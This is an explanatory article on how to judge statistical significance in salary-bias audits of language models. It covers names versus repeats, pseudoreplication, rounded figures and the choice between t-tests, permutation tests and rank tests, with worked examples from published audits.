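# Significance testing with few samples per group in bias audits: when a reported salary gap of a few percent is evidence of bias

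## How a salary audit of a language model works

In a salary audit of a language model, an auditor asks the model for salary figures for job candidates who are identical except for a cue to their demographic group, such as a first name, a pronoun or a stated gender. The auditor averages the figures for each group and reports the gap between the two averages as a percentage of one group's average (the reference group). Reported gaps are often between 0.5% and 5%. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so an auditor who finds a gap of 2% has to show that it isn't just random variation. Auditors usually do this with a significance test, which can easily give misleading results when samples are small or when the answers are less independent than they look.

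The best-known figures of this kind show a far larger gap, but they come from one answer for each gender. In July 2025 news sites reported that o3, a model then available in OpenAI's ChatGPT, had advised a man to ask for a salary of $400,000 and an otherwise identical woman to ask for $280,000. The earliest report appears to be The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025), which printed two screenshots credited to Ivan Yamshchikov, a professor at the Technical University of Applied Sciences Würzburg-Schweinfurt (THWS) in Germany. "The difference in the prompts is two letters," Yamshchikov told the site. The gap is 30% with the man as the reference group and 43% with the woman, so a percentage is hard to interpret unless the auditor names the reference group.

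TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report* presented the pair as one of the tests in a study that Yamshchikov co-wrote. The pair does not appear in that study, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3.1 8B) but not o3. The two figures are also absent from the university's announcement of the study, THWS's *Artificial Intelligence Gives Women Lower Salary Advice* (2025), so the screenshots are their only known source. For the published salary experiment, Sorokovikova and colleagues collected 30 answers for every combination of persona, seniority and professional field.

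One answer per group is not enough to distinguish bias from random variation. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at most settings it picks each token at random from likely candidates. The same prompt can therefore produce different salaries on different runs. In Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs*, a blogger describes a single test of the same prompt on o3, which gave the woman the higher figure.

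That test proves as little as the screenshots do, because two answers don't show how much answers to the same prompt vary. Suppose o3's answers to one unchanged prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $60,000 (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the mean), and gender makes no difference. Two answers would then lie $120,000 or more apart about one time in six. If the standard deviation were $20,000, a difference that large would turn up about once in 45,000 pairs. The reported pair would be unremarkable in the first case and close to decisive in the second, and the pair alone is not enough to determine which case applies. The Next Web also did not report how many answers the researchers drew before they took these screenshots, which matters because a striking pair is more likely to reach a newspaper than a dull one.

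### Matched candidates

Auditors borrowed their method from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send human employers applications that match in everything except a signal of identity, and then count the replies. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces the name-based version to labour economics, where otherwise identical résumés drew more callbacks under White-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 studies in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring. It also cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which a distinctively Black name lowered the rate of contact from employers by 2.1 percentage points, an effect too small to detect with a handful of applications.

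A salary audit puts the language model in the employer's place. The auditor takes a candidate profile, removes anything that reveals gender or race, adds a cue for one group, and records the salary the model gives. The auditor then repeats the prompt with a cue for another group. The candidate's experience and education stay the same, so they cannot explain a difference between the two salaries.

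Matched résumés are easier to test on a model than on an employer, because a personnel manager would notice the same résumé arriving under twelve names, while a model that handles each request separately has no record of the previous one. Keita and colleagues turned each of 2,484 public résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and gave all 29,808 versions to five models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran 24,024 matched pairs of Black and White résumés through each model it tested and compared callbacks instead of salaries.

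The averages from such experiments are very different from the o3 screenshots. Keita and colleagues tested each model in two recruiter roles, for a total of ten combinations of model and role. In all ten, the male versions had the higher mean salary, by 0.98% to 2.82% of the female mean. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, its average salary for White male versions was $899 higher than for White female versions. The difference could go either way on a single résumé, so an auditor who looked at only one might well have reported the opposite bias.

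### An audit with 320 first names

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit that shows most of the statistical difficulties, and it includes the names and prompts it used and a results table for every occupation. The audit's design is much less dated than its results, which cover GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3-70B-Instruct. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the results are not evidence about current systems.

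The researchers used first names to signal race and gender. They drew the names from American voter registration files and mortgage records, which give the probability that a person with a given name belongs to a particular racial or ethnic group, and kept those with a probability of at least about 80%. Social Security records supplied the gender. This gave 40 names for each of eight race-gender groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women), or 320 names in total.

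The candidates came from a public collection of biographies covering 28 occupations, from accountant to yoga teacher. For each occupation, Nghiem and colleagues picked ten biographies of men and ten of women. They had another model, GPT-4o, replace each person's name with a placeholder and change gendered pronouns to "they", then checked all 560 texts by hand. In each prompt, they told the model it was a hiring manager, gave it a biography with one of the 320 names filled in, and asked for an annual salary in US dollars and nothing else. Pairing every name with every biography took 716,800 prompts, which works out to two runs for each model. In a smaller experiment, they gave the model only a name, an occupation and a statement that the candidate met the minimum qualifications.

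The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0. At this setting the model always picks the most likely token, so repeating a prompt usually returns the same salary, though Keita and colleagues warn that identical outputs are not guaranteed. Most of the variation in this audit still comes from the names and biographies, and little comes from randomness in the model's answers.

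With identical biographies, average salaries for female and male names differed by up to 1.8%, and the gap between race-gender groups reached 5%. Each cell in the results table compares two groups in one occupation for one model. For nurses under Llama 3, the mean salary for Black women was 1.1% lower than the White men's mean of $97,438, a difference of about $1,070. The largest gap in the table is 8.0%, in favour of Hispanic women as rappers under GPT-3.5. Nghiem and colleagues also found that the groups' overall mean salaries differed by no more than 5%, so the reported 5% gap probably describes averages over occupations.

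The direction of the salary gap differed between groups. GPT-3.5 gave White women's names significantly lower salaries than White men's in 19 of the 28 occupations and significantly higher salaries in none. But each model gave Black men's names significantly higher salaries than White men's in 16 occupations. All these counts depend on the test used to decide which gaps are significant.

### From two averages to a p-value

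Significance testing starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption of no true difference. In a salary audit, this means that both groups have the same mean salary over all the names and answers the auditor might have sampled. The auditor then calculates how unusual the observed gap would be if that assumption were correct.

In an invented example, an auditor asks a model for a salary in one occupation, once for each of 40 men's names and 40 women's names. The salaries average $100,000 for the men's names and $98,500 for the women's names, a gap of 1.5%. The standard deviation within each group is $4,000.

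The average of 40 figures varies less than a single figure does, because high and low answers partly cancel. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of figures, which is 4,000 / √40, or about $632. The gap is the difference between two such averages, and because both are uncertain, its standard error is larger, at √(632² + 632²), or about $894. This is how much the estimated gap would typically vary if the auditor ran the audit again with fresh samples.

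The t-statistic is the observed difference divided by its standard error, or 1,500 / 894 = 1.68. If there were no true gap and the test's assumptions held, about 10% of such audits would produce a t-statistic at least this far from zero in either direction. That probability, about 0.10, is the p-value. One assumption is that the 80 figures are independent, which is often untrue in real audits.

Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. At this threshold, an auditor who tests many comparisons with no true gap will raise a false alarm in about one of twenty. The p-value in the invented audit is above 0.05. If the women's names had averaged $500 less, or $98,000, the t-statistic would have been 2.24 and the p-value about 0.03. The auditor would then have reported a significant gap of 2%, although the evidence would not have been very different.

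Nghiem and colleagues used this kind of t-test, with the 5% threshold, to compare male and female names without biographies. They found significant differences in 4 of 28 occupations for GPT-3.5 and in 12 for Llama 3.

A confidence interval expresses the same calculation in dollars. For the first version of the invented audit, the 95% interval extends 1.99 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from −$281 to $3,281, where a negative number means that the women's names did better. Over many audits, 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true gap. Because this interval includes zero, the result is not significant. It also includes $3,000, so the audit has not shown that the model treats the two groups alike. In the second version, the interval runs from $219 to $3,781 and excludes zero. Readers generally learn more from the interval than from the verdict because it shows which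 gaps remain plausible. A table that leaves cells without a significant difference blank, as the one by Nghiem and colleagues does, omits that information.

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) ran 6,000 open-ended requests for advice on job negotiations, half from women and half from men. Stating that the candidate was a man raised the recommended salary by $2,408, with a standard error of $159, a t-statistic of 15.1, a 95% interval of $2,097 to $2,720 and a p-value below 0.001. In a second experiment, they sent 80,000 queries that signalled gender through names and pronouns to four more recent models, one each from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6), Google, Meta and OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini). Every model recommended higher salaries for men, by $1,594 to $15,915. If the queries can be treated as independent,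 chance is not a plausible explanation for differences like these.

The calculation of a p-value assumes there is no gap, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean, as people often think, that there is a 3% probability that the model is unbiased. To get the probability that there is no gap, an auditor would also need to know how common true gaps are and how often the test detects them. In another invented example, 160 of 200 comparisons have no true gap, and the other 40 have one that the test detects half the time. At the 5% threshold, the auditor can expect 8 false alarms and 20 correct detections. So 8 of the 28 significant results, or 29%, would come from comparisons with no gap, even though every one of the 28 has a p-value below 0.05. This proportion would be lower if true gaps were more common.

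### Difference, cause and size

The statistics so far address only whether the figures for the two groups differ by more than noise would produce. Audit reports tend not to separate this question from whether the demographic cue caused the difference and whether the difference is large enough to matter. It makes sense to take the three questions in that order, since there is no point in looking for the cause of a gap that may be an accident of sampling.

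A small p-value does not identify the cause of a salary gap. Because the auditor changes part of the prompt and holds the rest fixed, a real difference must come from the change, but the change may include more than gender or race. Keita and colleagues point out that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, and that edits with no demographic content can also shift a model's output. In their main comparison, the male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name and pronouns. One candidate was a "technical lead" in the male version and a "people manager" in the female version. A gap between those versions is evidence that the model responds to the combined changes, but measuring the effect of gender alone requires a further experiment.

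A statistically significant gap can still be small, because with enough data almost any difference becomes significant. Nghiem and colleagues found both small and large gaps that were significant at the 5% level. GPT-3.5 recommended salaries 0.2% lower for Hispanic male paralegals than for White male paralegals, a difference of about $130 a year. Llama 3 recommended salaries 4.9% lower for Hispanic female surgeons than for White male surgeons, a difference of nearly $20,000.

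## What counts as one observation

A standard error shrinks as the number of observations grows, so the result of a significance test depends on what the auditor counts as an observation. In the invented audit of 80 names, each name produced one salary, so there were 80 observations. The count is less clear in real audits. When Nghiem and colleagues calculated the mean salary for White women as nurses under Llama 3, they averaged 1,600 salaries, one for each combination of 40 names, 20 biographies and two runs. One could argue for a sample size of 1,600 (salaries), 800 (combinations of name and biography), 40 (names) or 20 (biographies). For the same spread of figures, a standard error based on 40 observations is more than six times as large as one based on 1,600.

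### Why salaries vary within an audit

Some of the variation is between repeats of the same prompt, and setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all of it. At temperature 0, the model picks the token with the highest score, but computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a score. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests the machine is processing. The change is tiny, but it can determine which token is picked when two are almost tied, for example the first tokens of $95,000 and $100,000.

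Low temperature can also enlarge the gap between names, which matters more for an audit. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers $100,000 in 52% of runs for one name and in 48% of runs for another, and otherwise answers $95,000. The two names' averages differ by only $200. At temperature 0 the model gives each name its most likely answer every time, so repeated runs no longer vary, but the difference between the names grows to $5,000.

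Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured a shift of this kind on CRUXEval, a benchmark of questions about code. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from differences between questions at 0.2 and from random variation in the answers to each question at 0.8. Wang also calls low temperatures and fixed random seeds brittle, because they keep the answers stable only on exactly the same model.

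Names within a group vary too. The White men's names that Nghiem and colleagues used include Brady, Rex and Salvatore, which may suggest different ages or family backgrounds to a model. If the model gives Salvatore a higher salary than Brady in response to the same prompt, gender can't be the reason.

Salaries often vary far more between biographies than between names, since an experienced nurse earns more than a new one. Most of this variation cancels if the auditor sends every biography under every name, because both groups then contain the same candidates. The gap may still differ between biographies. If its standard deviation across biographies is 2%, an average over 20 biographies has a standard error of at least 2%/√20, or about 0.45%, however many names the auditor uses.

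The rest of the prompt can reverse a gap. When Nghiem and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only a name and an occupation, it recommended higher salaries for women's names than for men's among attorneys and physicians. When they added biographies, it recommended 1.1% less for White women than for White men as attorneys, and 1.9% less as physicians. An audit that uses a single prompt template has only one observation of how wording affects the gap, however many answers it collects.

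A precise result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next version. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues audited ChatGPT's salary advice and found major inconsistencies between versions (*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*).

### The variance of a gap

A short calculation shows how much an auditor gains from more repeats and how much from more names. Suppose that the auditor uses N names for each group and sends the prompt for each name K times. Two standard deviations describe the noise, both as percentages of the reference group's mean salary:

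- s_repeat is the standard deviation of a model's answers to one unchanged prompt.
- s_name is the standard deviation, within a group, of the names' long-run averages (the averages that an unlimited number of repeats would give).

Averaging K independent answers divides the variance of the repeats by K, but the name stays the same in all of them. The average for one name therefore has the variance

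s_name² + s_repeat²/K

The group's mean is an average over N such names, which divides everything by N:

s_name²/N + s_repeat²/(NK)

The gap is the difference between two group means. If the two sets of names are independent and vary equally, their variances add up:

variance of the gap = 2(s_name²/N + s_repeat²/(NK))

The standard error is the square root of this. Increasing the number of repeats, K, shrinks the s_repeat term but not the s_name term, so the variance cannot fall below 2·s_name²/N however many repeats the auditor runs. The auditor has to add names to get below that limit. At temperature 0, s_repeat is already close to zero, so 200 near-identical answers give little more information than one.

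In an invented example, an auditor uses 5 names per group and repeats the question 200 times for each name, which gives 1,000 answers per group. The standard deviation is 3% between the names' true averages and 5% between repeated answers for the same name. The variance of the gap is then 2(9/5 + 25/1,000) = 3.65, so the standard error is 1.91%. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 1.90%.

Suppose the auditor ignores the names and treats all 2,000 answers as independent. A single answer has a variance of 9 + 25 = 34, so the standard error comes out as √(2 × 34/1,000), or about 0.26%. An observed gap of 1% is then almost four standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0001. But the gap is only about half the correct standard error. A t-test with one average per name gives a p-value of about 0.6 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3.4% to 5.4%.

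This error makes the test useless. Even if the model treated men's and women's names alike on average, an auditor who made this mistake would report a significant gap in nearly four out of five such audits. In this example, the 1,000 answers in each group contain about as much information about the group as 19 independent answers would.

Spreading the same number of answers over more names gives a much more precise estimate of the salary gap. All the designs below use 1,000 answers per group and the same two standard deviations.

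| Names per group | Repeats per name | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1.91% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.97% |
| 40 | 25 | 0.71% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.26% |

The figure of 0.26% is correct only for the last design, in which every answer comes from a different name.

### Pseudoreplication

Treating answers that share a name, biography or prompt as independent evidence is a form of pseudoreplication. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced the term in 1984 for a common error in field experiments. Suppose a researcher fertilises one field, leaves another alone and measures 500 plants in each. That gives 1,000 measurements but only two fields. The plants in one field share soil, drainage and sunlight, so measuring more of them won't show whether the fertiliser or the field itself caused a difference between the two groups of plants.

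Herbert Clark described the problem for experiments with words in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). If people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, testing more people gives a more precise estimate of the difference between these nouns and these verbs, but it doesn't show that people read nouns faster in general, because another 20 nouns might be harder to read. *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) makes the same case for social psychology, where the stimuli are often photographs of people from different groups.

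In this terminology, names are a fixed factor if the auditor wants to know only about the names in the experiment, and a random factor if those names represent a larger set. The names in a salary audit correspond to Clark's nouns and verbs, and the repeats correspond to his readers.

Repeated runs of the same prompts are enough to support a claim about those exact prompts, such as whether o3 gave different advice in response to the two texts in the screenshots. With a repeat standard deviation of 5%, 200 runs of each prompt would measure the difference with a standard error of 0.5%. Likewise, the 30 repeats per prompt that Sorokovikova and colleagues collected support conclusions about the personas in their prompts. A company that uses one fixed prompt that states gender explicitly may need only repeats.

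An auditor needs many names to support a claim about a group. In the example with five names per group, the 1% gap is strong evidence that these two sets of names receive different average salaries, because the standard error for that narrower claim is only 0.22%. But two random sets of five men's names would typically differ by more than 1% as well, so the auditor has no good reason to attribute the gap to gender.

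The names must also represent the group the claim is about. Nghiem and colleagues drew names at random from pools of names strongly associated with a single racial or ethnic group, so their names can be treated as a sample, but only of names like these. Many Black women in the United States have first names that are common in several groups, and the audit provides no evidence about how a model treats those names.

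### 80,000 queries about job negotiations

The audit by Born and colleagues (October 2026) suits the formula well because it has 20,000 answers from each of its four models. The smallest gap in favour of men was $1,594, for Llama 3.3 70B, and the largest was $15,915, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average gap over the four models was $5,820, with a 95% interval of $5,547 to $6,092.

The paper's main text describes the names only as "multiple" and does not explain whether the standard errors allow for answers that share a name. The interval probably treats the answers as independent. Its width corresponds to a standard error of about $139, which is what 80,000 independent answers would give if salaries from the same model had a standard deviation of about $20,000. That is a plausible average, because the reported effect sizes (the gap divided by the standard deviation), which range from 0.14 to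 0.56, imply a standard deviation of at most about $11,400 for Llama and at least $28,400 for Claude.

How much this matters depends on the number of names and how much salaries vary between them. Suppose there were ten names for each gender. The standard error of a gap would then be at least s_name × √(2/10), where s_name is the standard deviation between names of the same gender. Claude's gap of $15,915 would remain significant unless s_name were about $17,000 or more, which seems unlikely for candidates with the same qualifications. Llama's gap of $1,594 would stop being significant if s_name reached about $1,700, or 1.1% of a $150,000 salary. If the answers are treated as independent, Llama's gap is about ten standard errors from zero.

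Born and colleagues used several names to limit the influence of any one name, and also ran analyses by name. They acknowledge that these steps cannot fully rule out effects of the race, age or social class that a name suggests. The agreement between the four models does not rule out such effects either. If all four received the same names, and the women's names happened to sound younger, for example, all four could have responded to that.

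Their earlier experiment with 6,000 queries avoids this difficulty because the candidates stated their gender outright. It covered three occupations and two ages, and the men received higher recommendations in all six combinations. Even if each combination counts as one observation, six out of six in the same direction has a p-value of about 0.03 (a coin would land on the same side six times in a row about once in 32 attempts). This is much weaker evidence than the p-value below 0.001 from the individual answers, but it does not depend on treating the 500 answers to each version of the scenario as independent observations.

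The pooled gap of $5,820 also depends heavily on which models are included. If each model counts equally, leaving out Claude lowers the average to about $2,500, far outside the reported interval. That interval describes the average of these four models. For a claim about language models in general, each model would be one observation, the standard error would be about $3,400, and the interval would include zero. Born and colleagues don't make that claim. They emphasise the direction of the gap and the result for each model, and say that their findings apply to the versions they tested.

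### One value per name

The easiest remedy for pseudoreplication is to average each name's answers before running the test. In the example with 5 names per group and 200 repeats per name, this reduces the 2,000 answers to ten averages, five in each group. The averages within a group have an expected standard deviation of √(9 + 25/200), or 3.02%, so the standard error of the gap is 3.02 × √(2/5), or 1.91%. This is the correct figure from the formula, and the auditor can get it without knowing s_name or s_repeat. When every name has the same number of repeats, averaging loses no information about the gap.

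In their experiment without biographies, Nghiem and colleagues asked for two salaries for each name and occupation, averaged them, and compared 160 men's names with 160 women's names. At temperature 0, the two answers would usually have been identical. Counting them separately would have doubled the sample without adding information and made the standard error too small by a factor of √2. A t-statistic of 1.5 (p = 0.13) would have become 2.12 (p = 0.03).

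Their analysis with biographies is less cautious. It uses a mixed model, a regression that here gives each biography its own salary level but does not account for variation between names. Each name appears with all 20 biographies, so if the audited model tends to give Salvatore high salaries, that tendency affects 20 combinations, which the analysis treats as separate evidence about White men.

Suppose, for illustration, that names have a standard deviation of 2% and the remaining variation between combinations of name and biography is 4%. With 40 names and 20 biographies per group, the correct standard error of the gap is 0.49%, but an analysis that ignores names gives 0.22%. Under GPT-3.5, the gap between White women and White men as nurses was 0.5%, which would be 2.2 standard errors from zero in the analysis without names but only 1.0 in the correct one. Llama 3's gap of 4.9% between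 Hispanic women and White men as surgeons would be ten standard errors from zero even in the correct analysis. Many entries in the results table are below 1%, and leaving names out of the analysis puts those entries in doubt.

Even 40 names may amount to fewer than 40 independent observations. The list of Black women's names includes Lakeisha, Lakesha, Lakeshia and Lakisha, and the list of Hispanic women's names includes Jessenia, Yesenia and Yessenia. A model probably responds similarly to such variants. An auditor could average the results for each set of variants into one value, or keep only one spelling.

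Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) applied the same idea to politicians, countries and companies in a much larger audit, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, which collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 models. For each task, they wrote about 1,000 sentences with a placeholder for a name. In one task, a model had to classify the severity of an ethical concern about a politician. Each sentence contained enough information to determine the right label, so changing the name should have made no difference.

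The researchers read the probability the model assigned to each possible label and calculated the average score these probabilities imply, instead of asking for many repeats. A single run is then enough to remove the variation between repeats. This method is practical when an answer is one of a few fixed labels and the model's probabilities are available. A salary can take many values and spans several tokens, so salary auditors usually have to sample.

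For each sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues then subtracted the average score across all names and divided by the standard deviation. They averaged the results over sentences to get one score per name for each task, then over tasks to get an overall score for each of 984 politicians and 1,200 companies.

Women politicians scored 0.075 on average and men −0.019, a difference of 0.094. The reported effect size is 0.989, which implies that the compared scores had a standard deviation of about 0.095. Scores for single sentences have a standard deviation of 1 by construction, so the effect size must come from averages. The sample had roughly 200 women and 780 men. If each politician counts once, the effect is about 12 standard errors from zero, so this result does not depend on the 1.9 billion data points being independent.

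Averaging corrects the number of observations but does not make the groups comparable. The models gave lower scores to politicians on the right and far right, who make up about 30% of the men in the sample and 17% of the women. Part of the difference between men and women may therefore be due to politics rather than gender. This problem is easier to avoid in a salary audit, where every name can appear with the same biographies.

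### Measuring the two kinds of noise

An auditor who reports only an average per name cannot tell whether the remaining uncertainty comes from too few names or too few repeats. Wang addresses this by measuring prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, separately from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two. In a salary audit, s_repeat² is the prediction noise, and s_name² is the part of the data noise that comes from names.

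The auditor estimates s_repeat² by calculating the variance of the repeats for each name and averaging these variances over the names. To estimate s_name², the auditor calculates the variance of the name averages within each group and subtracts s_repeat²/K, because those averages still contain some noise from the repeats. In the earlier example, the name averages have a variance of 9.125, and subtracting 25/200 leaves 9, so s_name is 3%.

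An estimate of s_name from only five names is rough, but it can still show where further queries would help. If the names had a standard deviation of 0.5% instead of 3%, and the repeats still had one of 5%, the gap would have a standard error of 3.2% with one answer for each of five names per group. Two hundred repeats per name would reduce it to 0.39%. Repeats would be a good use of the budget in this case, but they are a poor one when the names vary a lot.

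Running the whole audit several times doesn't show whether the gap would hold for other names, because each run uses the same ones. At temperature 0 the gap might hardly move between runs, even if another set of names would reverse it. Wang illustrates this with an exam of 100 true-or-false questions, on which one model gets 50 right and another 52. If both models always give the same answers, a second run will reproduce the difference exactly. But the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5 from one random set of questions to another, so the two extra correct answers are no evidence that the second model is better.

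Wang allows an exception when only the specific questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. Prediction noise is then the only noise to measure. The same exception applies to an audit of one exact prompt.

Across the benchmarks in the paper, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when two models answered the same questions, so averaging repeated answers helped considerably. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points for a significant result if the analysis ignored that both had answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowered the required difference to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowered it to between 2 and 4.

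Repeats may help salary audits less than they help the tests in Wang's data, which all have right and wrong answers. In those tests, two models can answer the same question, which removes much of the data noise. An auditor can do the equivalent with biographies by sending each one under both cues. Names can't be paired this way, because no woman's name matches Salvatore in everything except gender. The variation between names therefore stays in the gap, and it will often be a larger share of the noise than the differences between questions are in a benchmark.

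Wang's calculations also leave out clustering, in which several questions share material and their results are correlated. Clustering is extensive in salary audits, because each biography appears under dozens of names and each name appears with dozens of biographies. Averaging by name accounts for the clustering by name but treats the biographies as fixed, so the result applies only to those biographies. A claim about new names and new candidates needs an analysis that accounts for variation across both names and biographies.

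## Choosing a test for rounded and repeated salary figures

Language models mostly answer salary questions in round numbers. Geiger and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to recommend salaries only in steps of $5,000. An audit of one job can therefore contain thousands of answers but only three or four distinct values. Many names will tie, and sometimes every name in a group gets the same figure.

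A model that rounds its salary figures can still favour one group. Suppose a model recommends either $95,000 or $100,000 for a job, and gives the higher figure to 60% of men and 52% of women. The means are $98,000 and $97,600, a gap of $400, even though any two answers are either identical or $5,000 apart. Salaries that take only two values don't follow the bell curve that textbook tests assume, so the auditor has to choose a test carefully.

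### Mean and median gaps in ChatGPT's advice

In June 2024, Geiger and colleagues asked four versions of ChatGPT (two of GPT-3.5, plus GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) for an opening offer in a salary negotiation at Google. OpenAI has since replaced all four. Half of the prompts were written from the new employee's side and half from the hiring manager's. The prompts also varied the candidate's pronouns (he, she, they or none), university (50 options) and degree subject (19 options). The researchers sent each of the 7,600 resulting prompts to each version 13 times. The 395,200 queries cost $107.60 in total.

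The researchers rejected the t-test because the salaries did not follow a bell curve and varied more in some groups than in others. They used Dunn's test, which replaces each salary with its rank among all the answers and compares the groups' average ranks. They made 48 comparisons, one for each combination of six pairs of pronoun options, two kinds of prompt and four versions. Thirty were significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests.

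The gaps averaged $1,060 over all the comparisons, or about 1% of the salary. According to the paper's text, the mean gap was below $2,500 in 28 of the 30 significant comparisons, but its table shows 26. All four versions recommended significantly more for "he" than for "she" when an employee asked, by $783 to $1,324. When a hiring manager asked, the four gaps ranged from $331 in favour of "he" to $551 in favour of "she", and none was significant.

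In 16 of the 30 significant comparisons, the median gap was zero. The median is the middle salary when they are sorted, and with rounded salaries it can only move in steps. In the invented example above, more than half of each group gets $100,000, so both medians are $100,000 and the gap is zero. If 51% of one group and 49% of the other got $100,000, the median gap would be $5,000 and the mean gap only $100.

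One version of GPT-3.5 recommended $3,936 more on average to employees who gave the pronouns "they/them" than to those who gave none, but the medians were equal. For GPT-4o, the median was $140,000 for "he" and $135,000 for "she", while the means differed by only $809. Nghiem and colleagues also found nearly identical medians for men and women, and used means to compare the models' gender gaps with American pay statistics. The mean is usually the better summary of rounded salaries, especially if the auditor also reports what share of each group received each figure.

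Geiger and colleagues treated all their answers as independent, with 12,350 for each pronoun option in each kind of prompt. They also ignored the matching in their design, which pairs every pronoun option with the same 950 combinations of university and subject. For a claim about these exact prompts, the repeats are legitimate evidence, and ignoring the matching makes the test more cautious because differences between universities and subjects remain in the noise. A matched test would probably have found more significant gaps. The audit is weaker evidence about pronouns in salary advice generally, because it used only two wordings and the gap between "he" and "she" was significant in just one of them.

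### What each test tests

Statistical software will run any of the methods below on a table of salaries, but they test different hypotheses and fail in different ways.

| Method | What it tests or estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test on name averages | Whether the groups have the same mean | Unreliable with few names and many ties |
| Mann–Whitney test on name averages | Whether a random man's figure is above a random woman's as often as below it | Can contradict the mean gap |
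| Permutation test across names | Whether the names' salaries are unrelated to their group labels | Cannot reach significance with very few names |
| Paired t-test on biographies | Whether the mean difference within a biography is zero | Treats the names as fixed |
| Cluster bootstrap | A confidence interval for the gap | Too narrow with few clusters |
| Mixed model | Whether the mean gap is zero, given several sources of variation | Misleading if it omits a source |

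Welch's t-test is a good default when the auditor has one average for each name. Unlike Student's t-test, it doesn't assume that salaries vary equally in both groups. Rounding does little harm with 40 names per group, because the mean of 40 figures roughly follows a bell curve even if the individual figures don't. The exception is a group in which nearly all the names have the same average.

The Mann–Whitney test compares ranks, and Dunn's test does the same for more than two groups. The Mann–Whitney test can give a significant result when the groups have equal medians, as the ChatGPT results show, although researchers often describe it as a comparison of medians. The group with the lower mean can even have the higher ranks. Suppose a model gives $150,000 to one man in ten and $100,000 to the rest, while half of the women get $100,000 and half get $105,000. The mean is $105,000 for men and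 $102,500 for women. But if we pick one man and one woman at random, the woman has the higher salary 45% of the time and the man only 10%. An auditor who reports a gap in means should therefore use a test that compares means.

### A permutation test by hand

A permutation test measures how often randomly shuffling the group labels would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. In a hypothetical audit with four names per group, the men's names receive one salary of $105,000 and three of $100,000, and the women's names receive one of $100,000 and three of $95,000. The means are $101,250 and $96,250, a gap of $5,000 or 4.9%.

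If gender made no difference, the men could have had any four of the eight figures, which gives 70 possible choices. The men's mean is at least $5,000 higher only if they have the single $105,000 and three of the four figures of $100,000, which can happen in 4 ways. The gap is just as large in the other direction if the women have those figures, which can also happen in 4 ways. The p-value is therefore 8/70, or about 0.11.

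Welch's t-test on the same eight figures gives a p-value of 0.03. It assumes that the names' salaries follow a bell curve, but eight figures with only three distinct values cannot support that assumption. The Mann–Whitney test gives the same 0.11 if the software counts all 70 arrangements. With the usual large-sample approximation, it gives 0.04 or 0.06, depending on whether the software applies a small correction for the jumps between possible rank totals. An auditor could therefore get a significant or a non-significant result from the same data by changing a software setting.

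No split of these eight figures into two groups of four produces a gap above $5,000, so 0.11 is the smallest p-value they can give. If every man's name had received $100,000 and every woman's name $95,000, the same $5,000 gap would have had a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029, which is the minimum for four names per group. With three names per group, the p-value can't fall below 0.10, however strongly the model favours men, and the only way to get a lower one is to add names.

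A permutation test also works when a t-test cannot. If five men's names all receive $100,000 and five women's names all receive $95,000, there is no variation within either group, so the standard error is zero and the t-statistic, which divides by it, is undefined. The permutation test gives a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008.

There are about 10²³ ways to divide 80 names into two groups of 40, so a computer tries perhaps 10,000 random ones. Each shuffle must keep all the answers for a name together, because shuffling labels across individual answers would be pseudoreplication again.

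### Small samples and the bell curve

The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent figures approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued that AI researchers should not rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 pass-or-fail answers and a known true success rate, then counted how often each kind of interval contained that rate. Even with 100 answers, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

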